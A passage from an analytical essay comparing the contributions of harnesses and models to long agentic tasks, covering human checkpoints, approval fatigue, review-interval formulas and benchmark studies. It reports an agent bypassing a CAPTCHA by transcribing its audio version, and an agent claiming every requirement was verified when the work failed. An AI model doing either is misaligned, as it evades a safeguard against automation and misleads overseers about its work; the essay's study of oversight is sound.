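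In a December 2024 review of the post, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, called its main point correct but obvious. Investors who complain that AI can't pursue a distant goal and people worried about AI who are relieved that it can't have noticed the same thing. Byrnes also thought Soares had ignored some ways out, such as an AI that wants to finish a task but wants even more to act with integrity. Byrnes pairs inventive solutions with cheating on the measure of success in the same way, and the *EdgeBench* cases fit this well, because finding the one folder that nobody checks takes the same sort of resourcefulness as a three-day migration.

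A little statistical evidence supports the correlation itself. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* compared agents' scores on simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability with their scores on SWE-bench, the set of software bugs. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. This is roughly what Soares's argument predicts, but it could also be because better models tend to do better at everything. Fixing one bug is also not a very long task.

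### Who did the steering

In the harness that Ma and colleagues built, the record provided continuity by preserving what the user had asked for, what was finished and the evidence for it. The rules kept unaudited claims from counting. The model made all the decisions that depended on the situation. It chose which requirement to take up next, turned it into a contract, judged whether the evidence was good enough and decided when the whole task was done. When the Wireshark dialog froze, an executor could not have learned from the record how to get the evidence without the dialog. The model had to work that out, which is steering in Soares's sense.

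But steering from round to round took very little of the model's time. The manager had at most five minutes per round, used between 2% and 8% of the tokens, and never saw an executor's full history. Only the record remained after the manager made each decision. Soares is right that a list doesn't steer the work, but it can let a series of short-lived calls steer in the same direction.

This falls short of full absorption in two respects. Every role received the original task, so every part of the system worked with the goal available. Each executor session could also run for half an hour and include its own planning, rather than being a single short call.

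*EdgeBench* also gives some evidence that keeping more of the work in context helps. On 42 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 did better with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. The gap was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, even though the agent could keep files outside the context window in both conditions.

In one run from the same benchmark, an agent using GPT-5.5 was reconstructing the first detection of gravitational waves, and only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score. After about four hours of general changes with diminishing returns, it saw from the judge's separate marks that its figures for the speed and separation of the two orbiting objects were limiting its score. It spent an hour on those figures and raised their mark from 64 to 89. A manager could probably have identified the weak component from a table of marks, but may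 have needed more of the run's history to know which corrections were still worth trying.

Whether a system can pursue a goal that no single model call pursues depends on how much of the planning is done beforehand. MAKER pursued such a goal by following a strategy that people had supplied. On tasks with surprises, Ma and colleagues' harness worked in rounds and produced results that no single call worked on from beginning to end, but in each round at least one call had to consider the whole goal and decide what would bring it closer. Neither experiment tried to complete a task with surprises using only calls that each saw just their own piece.

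Neither one tried Christiano's test, which would be easy to run. Someone could change a requirement in the record halfway through a task and see whether the next manager follows the new requirement. If the company decided on Saturday to move only its business customers, a manager that relied on the record should change course at once, but one with a strong tendency to finish half-done work might not. Even if the manager follows the record well, a person may still have to make some decisions, such as which of two conflicting balances to trust.

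## Human checkpoints during the work

At a human checkpoint, the system stops until a person has reviewed, corrected or approved the work. For example, someone in the accounts department might make a phone call to settle which of two conflicting balances is right. With enough checkpoints, a three-day job could consist of short stretches of model work, with a person giving direction between them. Whether this works depends on which decisions people have to make, how often they have to make them, and how many errors they catch.

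### Approving, reviewing and interrupting

Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft interface for an agent that works in a web browser, offers most kinds of checkpoint. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the user can edit the plan before work starts, approve actions that can't be undone, take over the browser at any time, and check the final answer.

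A human can give the model direction by reviewing its plan before approving it. On Friday morning, the finance director could reject a plan that sends out invoices before anyone has compared the totals. But the model still has to detect later that the negative discounts have disrupted the approved plan.

Approving single actions lets people catch errors just before they take effect. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code needed the user's approval by default to run a command or change a file until August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex needs approval to act outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and the user can approve the action once or allow that type of action for the whole session. The model still chooses what to propose, and the request may not contain enough information for the user to judge it. For example,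 a command to delete rejected invoice lines looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know why the new system rejected them.

A person who reviews a finished part, such as the first 5,000 customers, can compare the result with Friday's balances and decide whether the work should continue. The comparison can reveal errors that no single command would show. But between reviews, the model has to recover from failures by itself, and it may build on a mistake for hours.

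A user who can interrupt at any time can change the goal, correct a mistake or end the run, but only after noticing that something is wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight people who had supervised agents. Six said they were unsure when to look, even though they could take control. Even when a failure is visible, people may have no meaningful chance to stop the action before it takes effect, as happened in 60 of 695 cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026).

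An agent can also stop to ask a person a question. A programmer could require this whenever two balances conflict, but for problems that nobody foresaw, the model has to recognize that there is a decision for a person to make.

### How long agents run between interventions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so it probably reflects users' growing trust and ambition as well as better models.

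People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

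Users and Claude both used these stops largely to settle what to do next. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although this doesn't show that it asked at the right moments.

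*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) independently collected almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Turn lengths in the Claude Code sessions were similar to those in Anthropic's data, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. But Claude asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than in Anthropic's data. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, and in 45.7% they waited until the agent had finished and then rejected the result, corrected it or reported a failure.

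In ordinary coding, then, a person typically checks the work every minute or so and often redirects it. This is fairly close to a system in which the model does bounded pieces of work and a person keeps track of the goal. But many short turns are simple questions about existing code, so the figures aren't evidence that agents need this much steering. Anthropic believes models could handle more autonomy than their users give them.

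Heavy users already run several agents at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on a day in June, while employees at the 99th percentile got through about 71 hours of agent work a day. Nearly 29% of employees who used Codex had at least five agents running together at some point in a week, whereas two thirds of users in other organizations never had more than one. OpenAI places no limits on its employees' use, so it is far from a typical company.

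Someone who spent a full eight-hour day reviewing 71 hours of agent work would have less than seven minutes for each hour of it. Pull requests, the sets of changes that developers submit for review, are also getting bigger. The median has more than doubled in size since January, according to Cursor, which makes a code editor.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the error in just 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five.

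Skill in Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Some tasks had an obvious error that made the checks fail. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. If the effect is real, good work by an agent quickly makes people less careful, and reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. Feedback may counteract this. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, their success with hidden errors rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain part of the gain.

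The best evidence on the volume of permission requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a coding environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

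The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the billing team would. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. The low overall rate may therefore not carry over to real work, but a decline over a session is to be expected when people have approved dozens of harmless commands in a row.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Most commands are harmless, so careful reviewers would also approve most requests, and people may reject a sound plan because they want something else. Even so, users seem much more likely to make a real decision when asked to approve a plan than when asked to permit a command.

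Anthropic's automated check, which uses a separate classifier, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. OpenAI similarly has a second agent review Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox, partly because users approve commands they don't fully understand. A harness can therefore take over much of the checking for recognizable dangers, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But it can't determine which of two conflicting balances is right when the answer isn't in any file.

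Better displays have helped less than one might hope. In an early test of Magentic-UI, a participant read in the agent's log that three items were in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed two. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

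People also miss errors in work done by other people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials in which researchers planted major errors in scientific papers. In one trial, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors, and in another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Short training courses helped only a little.

### How long to wait between reviews

Computer operators faced a similar scheduling problem long before AI agents existed. If a machine crashes hours into running a program, the program has to restart from its last saved state. Saving more often reduces the work that has to be repeated, but each save takes time. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young approximated the interval between saves that best balances the two.

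Let C be the time one review takes, M the average working time between faults, and T the time between reviews. For each hour of work, reviews add C/T hours. A fault occurs every M hours and, on average, costs half an interval of repeated work. The total overhead per hour is approximately

C/T + T/(2M)

which is smallest when

T = √(2CM)

Young applied the formula to an IBM mainframe that failed about every 15 hours and took 15 seconds to save its state. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes. The following table is only an illustration of the formula for an agent, assuming each review takes six minutes (C = 0.1 hours).

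| Average time between faults (M) | Best time between reviews | Share of running time spent on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.6 hours | 14% |
| 8 hours | 1.3 hours | 7% |
| 32 hours | 2.5 hours | 4% |

The interval between reviews grows with the square root of the time between faults, so an agent that works sixteen times as long between faults still needs a quarter as many reviews. The overhead also falls to a quarter. *Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) gives the fraction of time spent on checkpoints and repeated work as about √(2C/M), where C is the time one checkpoint takes and M is the average time between faults.

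Based on the table, the person with 71 hours of agent work a day would need about 56 reviews, taking 5.6 hours, if faults occur every eight hours. If faults occur every two hours, the reviews would take more than eleven hours. The rule also treats an hour of a reviewer's time as no more costly than an hour of the agent's. A company that values the reviewer's time more highly would choose longer intervals.

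The formula also assumes that reviewers find every fault and that each fault wastes only the work done since the last stop. Young assumed that the operator learns of a failure as soon as it happens, but an agent's mistake may go unnoticed until the next review. If the agent can keep everything it did before the mistake, the average loss is still half an interval and the formula holds. If it has to go back to the last approved state, it loses the whole interval, and the best spacing becomes √(CM). With a fault every eight hours, that means a review every 54 minutes instead of every 76.

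Missed faults change the result more. Suppose each review has a 39% chance of catching a fault, the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed hidden errors. A fault would then survive an average of one and a half reviews. The best interval in the same example would fall to about 38 minutes, and the total overhead would double. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every review has the same chance of catching the fault, and someone who accepted the deletion of the discount lines on Saturday may never look at them again. The formula also makes reviews more frequent when reviewers miss more, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that people miss more when they have more to approve.

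The time each review takes also varies. If the reviewer takes half an hour to notice that the agent is waiting, a six-minute review stops the work for 36 minutes, and the best interval between reviews rises to about three hours. Reading time usually grows with the amount of work, too. If each hour of agent work adds three minutes of reading to the fixed six minutes per review, the best interval stays the same, but the added reading increases the working time by 5% however reliable the agent becomes.

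Scheduled reviews, however frequent, don't suit actions that the agent can't undo. If an agent emails 40,000 wrong invoices, a review an hour later is too late, so the agent has to stop for review before sending them. This may not require many stops. Anthropic's analysis of how customers use its models through their own software classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, although a model made the classifications and couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests.

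Zhou and colleagues extended the rule so that each step can have its own chance of failure. In an example with five steps, the first two succeed 70% of the time and the rest 85% to 90%. The best schedule has checks after the second and third steps, then lets the last two run together. They based the model on how people in their earlier interviews handled errors. Users who saw a wrong result usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake and told the agent how to correct it. The agent then redid the work from there.

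In an experiment with 48 people, checks during the work reduced the time to complete tasks by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The researchers simulated the agents and chose tasks with fairly clear right answers. They compared their schedule of checks only with checking at the end, so the experiment supports checking during the work but doesn't show that their schedule is the best one.

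### Oversight that the law requires

Some organizations will need human oversight whether or not it improves the work. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too readily, override its output and stop it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Moving invoices from one database to another would probably not count as high-risk.

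The Act does not generally require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues against such requirements because they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in the answer, but the evidence on permission requests supports it on this point. A company could comply with an approval rule by having a clerk click through hundreds of requests a day, and the clerk would probably approve most of the dangerous ones.

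## How much depends on the harness and how much on the model

Researchers can roughly separate the model's contribution to a long task from that of the harness, the software around the model, by running one model in several harnesses and several models in one harness. Some find that the harness hardly matters, and others that it matters more than the model.

### Coding products and simple loops

In February 2026, METR checked whether using its own general-purpose harnesses had made its time horizon estimates too low. It had measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop, and GPT-5 in Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one model call gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals, and the harness carries out the highest-rated one. METR then measured Opus 4.5 again in Claude Code and GPT-5 again in Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized for their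 own models.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex gave a significantly longer time horizon than the harness METR compared it with. When METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its horizon. METR could still have missed a moderate gain, because estimates of time horizons are very uncertain.

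The tests also left out the user who would normally check in on the agent's work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work, though no user was there to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added a control that most comparisons lack by rerunning the same model in the same harness. They tested seven models in two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and doesn't manage its context. On the 45 SWE-bench tasks that take people at least an hour, changing the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same harness, while changing the model changed 26%.

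If a harness supplied some ability of its own, we would expect it to beat other harnesses on the same tasks each time. Liu and Han tested this with two Qwen models. In each of two rounds, 12 tasks were solved with only one of the two harnesses being compared. The successful harness was the same in both rounds for five of these tasks and different for seven. When they compared the two models instead, the same model succeeded both times on 10 of 15 such tasks.

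On the easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models. With Claude Opus 5.5, each solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks. Running out of context ended 11 of 45 runs with Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent, but the damage was limited because the model also failed most of those tasks in the other harnesses.

These results are consistent with the harness being only an interface. But they come mostly from repairs that a person could finish within four hours, and a simple loop might do worse on a job that lasts for days.

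### Dividing up the variation

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue almost the opposite for long tasks. Their "Binding Constraint Thesis" is that among models of comparable strength, scores often vary at least as much with the harness as with the model. Drawing on control theory, they regard the harness as the controller of the whole system because a model receives only the information the harness gives it. On this view, a better model may make fewer errors, but how the system responds to an error depends on the harness.

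They divide the variation in scores into three parts. If B is the score of model M in harness H, then

Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + interaction

where E_H and E_M are averages over the harnesses and over the models. The first term measures how much the models differ once each has been averaged over all the harnesses. The second measures how much the harnesses differ once averaged over all the models. The interaction is what remains, because some harnesses suit some models better than others. It would be zero if moving from one harness to another added the same number of points to every model's score. The thesis is that the second and third terms together outweigh the first.

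Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of harness and model by running GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses they built. The minimal one kept the whole history, returned raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The second compressed the history, returned clearer errors and retried failed calls. The third also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. On 100 SWE-bench tasks, the models scored 52% to 55% in the minimal harness and 60.5% to 65.5% in the third, but never differed by more than five points within one harness. The variance between harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. More computation can't explain the improvement, since every model used fewer tokens in the third harness than in the minimal one.

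But the ratio depends heavily on what they compared. They chose models within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard and harnesses designed to differ. Even the fullest harness may have limited the models, because it allowed only 50 steps and 4,096 tokens per reply. GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% overall, and 91 of the 100 tasks take a person less than an hour, so it can't have solved more than about 70% of those shorter tasks. Liu and Han got about the same from a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in mini-SWE-agent.

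*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 12 models, five harnesses and 53,100 runs on everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. The tasks are short, with a median run of under three minutes even in the slowest harness, so Zhang and colleagues' thesis does not cover them.

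Some of the differences between harnesses also came from what the graders required. On the restaurant task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine attempts in Codex only because it didn't name the files it had relied on, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw, another harness. When Koc and colleagues rescored all the tasks without the requirements to name sources and avoid outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first.

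### Sixty-six pairings

Harder and longer tasks are a better test of the thesis. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. It also included Claude Code and Codex with their makers' own models, for 66 combinations in all. On Terminal-Bench 4, agents had up to eight hours for each of 63 difficult command-line tasks. The table shows how many they solved.

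| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 25.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | 24.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Average | 20.4 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 19.9 |

Claude beat GPT by five tasks in OpenHands but lost to it by 19 in Pi, a harness with only four basic tools. A company's own harness was not always the best one for its model. GPT did not get its highest score in Codex on any of the three benchmarks, while Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two of them.

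A poor match between model and harness could also be expensive. GPT solved 60% of the tasks in Pi at $4.66 per task. In DeepSeek's harness it solved 52%, and the cost rose to $19.94 per task because it made more than four times as many model calls. Claude cost about $13 per task in OpenHands and $20 in Pi, where it solved only about half as many tasks.

I calculated the following split of the variation between model, harness and interaction from Li and colleagues' table; it doesn't appear in their paper. Claude solved 25.75 tasks on average, and OpenHands did half a task better than the average harness, so without any interaction Claude in OpenHands would have solved about 26. It solved 36, and the difference of nearly ten tasks counts as interaction. Squaring the differences for each part and adding them up over all twenty combinations attributes 88% of the variation to the model, 2% to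 the harness and 10% to the interaction.

The model's share is large mainly because the comparison includes Kimi and DeepSeek, which are much weaker on these tasks. With only Claude, GPT and GLM, the model accounts for 48%, the harness for 11% and the interaction for 41%. The next table compares these shares with those from the other experiments. Koc and colleagues published their shares, and those for Zhang and colleagues come from applying the same formula to their scores.

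| Comparison | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 similar models, 3 harnesses | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Koc and colleagues, 11 models, 5 harnesses | 96% | under 1% | 4% |
| Koc and colleagues, 5 strongest models | 66% | 17% | 18% |
| Li and colleagues, 5 models, 4 harnesses | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues, 3 strongest models | 48% | 11% | 41% |

The same formula therefore attributes 88% to the harness in one experiment and 88% to the model in another. A share of variation depends on which models and harnesses are compared, and it doesn't measure how much of the work either one does. If every model in a comparison were equally good, the model's share would be zero, even though no harness could solve any task without a model.

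The interaction shares for Li and colleagues are probably too high. They ran each combination only once, so random variation between runs counts as a real difference, and much of it ends up in the interaction. For the three strongest models, the number of tasks solved could vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of up to about four, the upper limit if every task is equally uncertain. Noise of that size would account for about half of the interaction and for the entire harness share among those three models. If the results varied only as much as Liu and Han's reruns did, noise would account for about a sixth of the interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a better design, which repeats each combination so that the noise can be measured separately.

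Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands could therefore be chance, and so could the reversal of the ranking. But the change from five tasks ahead in OpenHands to 19 behind in Pi is about three standard errors even with the larger estimate of noise, so the choice of harness very probably affected the two models differently.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their thesis would be refuted if scores on long tasks varied more between comparable models than between harnesses. Among Claude, GPT and GLM, the average variance between models in the same harness was 1.7 times the average variance between harnesses for the same model. These three models may not be comparable enough for this to refute the thesis, but Zhang and colleagues admit that they have no independent test of comparability. If only models with almost equal scores count as comparable, we should expect the harness to explain most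 of the remaining variation.

### What happened after an error

Li and colleagues also read ten matched pairs of runs, in which the same model attempted the same task in two harnesses, OpenHands and Pi. They found 192 signs of failure that an agent could have acted on. The model responded to 180 of them on its own, without any prompt or automatic repair from the harness. In 133 cases it diagnosed the problem or made a targeted fix, and this worked 116 times. This is evidence against the idea that recovery comes from the harness and doesn't improve with the model.

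Success often depended, however, on whether the harness reported a failure in a form the model could use. In one task, Kimi had to edit a picture with the image program GIMP. It left out the command that closes the program, so GIMP kept waiting for input. The Pi harness sets no time limit on commands by default, so the run hung until its 40-minute deadline and produced nothing. Kimi made the same mistake in the openJiuwen harness, which stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing command, found that GIMP had already saved the picture, checked it and finished 11 minutes after the run began.

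OpenHands has a different weakness, which is that it ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action several times. This stopped 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept leaving a required part out of its file edits. In one, Kimi had designed a repair to a payment system but was stopped before it had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen. Pi's missing time limit had stopped Kimi, but GPT set its own limits on more than half of its commands in Pi, which protected it. The missing limit is therefore a serious problem for Kimi and a minor one for GPT, which is how an interaction between harness and model arises.

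### Lost ability and supplied agency

The harness made a large difference to Kimi's GIMP task by stopping a command and reporting that it had done so. Kimi did the rest, including all the planning. A poor harness can prevent a model from using ability it already has, and fixing that harness raises the score even though the model still does the same planning and judgment. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show whether a harness supplied something the model lacked or only stopped wasting the model's ability.

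Many of the largest harness effects seem to come from harnesses that keep a model from using ability it already has. In one earlier study that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In their own experiment with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight or nine points, apparently because it didn't let the model continue after a reply reached the length limit. Thirty-four runs ended this way, and 33 failed. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents follow a bank's rules of conduct. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work, but 82.1% when it could find the rules only by searching.

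Longer tasks show a similar pattern. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of two to twelve hours. Each model ran in Claude Code, in its own maker's harness and in OpenCode, although for Opus the first two are the same. The models ranked in the same order in every harness, and no model's best score from three attempts changed by more than 0.035 between harnesses, on a scale from zero to one. Kimi's average score was about 0.05 higher outside Claude Code, so the other harnesses helped it reach its good results more often but hardly improved its best result.

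Features meant to supply judgment have a weaker record. openJiuwen prompts an agent to check every requirement again before it can finish. This led to more testing but didn't decide the outcome of any matched pair that Li, Zhou and colleagues read. Of Kimi's 45 failures on Terminal-Bench 4 in this harness, 35 ended with a report that every requirement had been verified. In one, Kimi had to build a simulated game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. The harness left Kimi to choose what to compare, and Kimi compared its picture with the wrong frame of its own model. It found no differences and reached the same conclusion when prompted to check again, but the grader found 123 wrong pixels.

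A harness can sometimes supply persistence, though not always the kind a user wants. In three harnesses, GPT stopped at a CAPTCHA, a test designed to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to solve it. Two of the runs ended there and failed. In the third, the openJiuwen harness sent a general message to continue working. GPT then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and completed the task. The harness kept the run going, but GPT had to find the method itself. A user might well have preferred that GPT stop at the CAPTCHA, as it did in the two failed runs.

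*Beyond Final Scores* gives a more useful example. A model improved the instructions and automatic prompts in Claude Code over four rounds, after inspecting how another model, LongCat-2.0, worked on three tasks. The new version included a reminder to save the best result and, after every five saved changes, a prompt to consider whether progress had stalled and whether a bigger change was needed. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

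The average gain was 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop the harness and 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, with no clear gain on different kinds. The harness determined when to reconsider the plan and the model chose the new plan, as partial absorption would predict. Ma and colleagues' harness produced larger gains on long tasks, but the model made the decisions there too.

### What a test of supplied agency would need

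A convincing test would start with a simple loop that already stops hung commands, returns readable errors, preserves files and lets the model continue after a long reply. Researchers would then add one function at a time, such as a planner or a check for unfinished work, and let the simple loop use the same amount of computation by making more attempts. Otherwise, a gain might come only from fixing faults or from trying more often.

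Researchers would also have to finish the harness before anyone saw the tasks, and the tasks would have to include situations the designers had not anticipated. Otherwise, the designers might do the planning themselves, as they did for MAKER. If the harness uses a second model to replan, researchers could replace that model with a weaker one. A large drop in performance would show that the second model had been supplying much of the judgment.

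Repeated runs would show whether the harness consistently solves tasks that the model fails in the simple loop. Testing full absorption would also require limiting every call to a small part of the job. None of the experiments described here meets all these conditions.

In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) test a harness of the same name, built for small models that run on an ordinary computer. They gave a Gemma model of about two billion parameters 18 tasks that required it to produce files. The model scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other harnesses. Much of this gap probably arose because the other harnesses kept the model from using ability it already had. They were designed for large models and mostly for other operating systems, and 53 of their 54 runs with this model stopped within two minutes, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes.

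Their second experiment is more informative. Mingbird prevents an agent from finishing if it detects that the work is incomplete, for example because a file is missing or a test fails. Wang and Huang switched off five of its six completion checks and reminders and left everything else unchanged. On 18 tasks not used in the design, each run three times, the average score fell from 0.861 to 0.710. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.064 to 0.246. In a separate test, they added an instruction to verify every required file and continue if anything was missing, but this didn't measurably reduce Mingbird's lead over the other harnesses.

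This is fairly good evidence that software can supply part of one function, deciding when to stop. The model would have stopped too early, and a programmer's check made it continue. But such checks can recognize only the kinds of unfinished work that the programmer anticipated, and the model still has to do the missing work. In a later version, a four-billion-parameter model alternated between loading two sets of instructions until it reached the step limit, without writing a file. Mingbird's loop detector didn't stop it because it looked for the same call repeated in a row.

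### Whether weak models gain more

If a harness can supply what a model lacks, weak models should gain the most. Mingbird's advantage over the best other harness was largest for the smallest model, at 0.55. But it was 0.07 at four billion parameters, 0.13 at 12 billion and 0.05 at 35 billion, so it did not shrink steadily with size. The comparison had only one model of each size, from different families, and most of the advantages at the larger sizes could be due to chance.

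Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer pattern in *AUTOLAB*, using 25 of the tasks later used in *Beyond Final Scores*. They ran four models in a standard harness, in Pi and in a modified mini-SWE-agent with instructions to keep improving the solution rather than submit the first version that worked. Compared with the standard harness, the modified mini-SWE-agent raised MiMo-V2.5's average score by 0.20 and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 0.13, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.03. They explain that persistence lets a weaker model find by trial and error a solution that a stronger model finds at the first attempt.

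"Weak" has a narrow meaning here, though. GPT-5.4 was not ahead of the others in the standard harness, where it tended to stop early. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall score of the four, and its published averages imply that it gained about 0.14 from the modified harness, roughly as much as DeepSeek. Kimi scored 0.21 in Pi and 0.64 in the modified harness, but each attempt cost about five times as much in the modified harness, so part of the difference comes from doing more work. The two harnesses also probably differed far more in how strongly they urged the agent to continue than the commercial harnesses in *Beyond Final Scores* did. This may be why Xu and colleagues found changes in the ranking and the later study did not.

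Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the support a model needs depends more on its habits than on its overall strength. Kimi needed a harness that caught its malformed edits, while GPT benefited from one that interfered very little. A model that stops early, or that often makes a particular kind of error, can gain a lot from a harness if it can otherwise do the task.

A better harness does little for a model that is too weak. In *ShellBench*, the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, scored between 15% and 21% in all five harnesses, while GPT-6 Astra scored at least 55% in every one. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers a wider set of benchmarks, with eight models and four harnesses, and reports that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses.

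## Training planning, memory and recovery into the model

A harness works with the abilities the model already has. Developers can also change the model by letting it attempt whole tasks and making the behavior in its better attempts more likely. Researchers call this agentic reinforcement learning, and it produces end-to-end trained agents. It also allows a fairly direct test of whether the model or the harness can supply planning and memory, because researchers can compare a base model in a hand-built pipeline, the same model trained on the same tasks, and a combination of the two.

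### Learning from whole attempts

Suppose a developer wants a model that is good at migrating billing systems. Practicing on a live database would be too risky, so the developer collects copies of many old databases, each with its own oddities. The model attempts the first migration eight times. In each attempt it calls tools and reads the results until it stops, while the training software records everything the model writes. A program then compares the customers' balances before and after the migration and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if they all match and 0 if they don't.

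A widely used method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7, and each failure about −0.6. The software adjusts the model's weights so that, in similar situations, the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the failed ones. It ignores text from the tools, since the model didn't choose it, and limits the size of each adjustment. The slightly changed model then attempts more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

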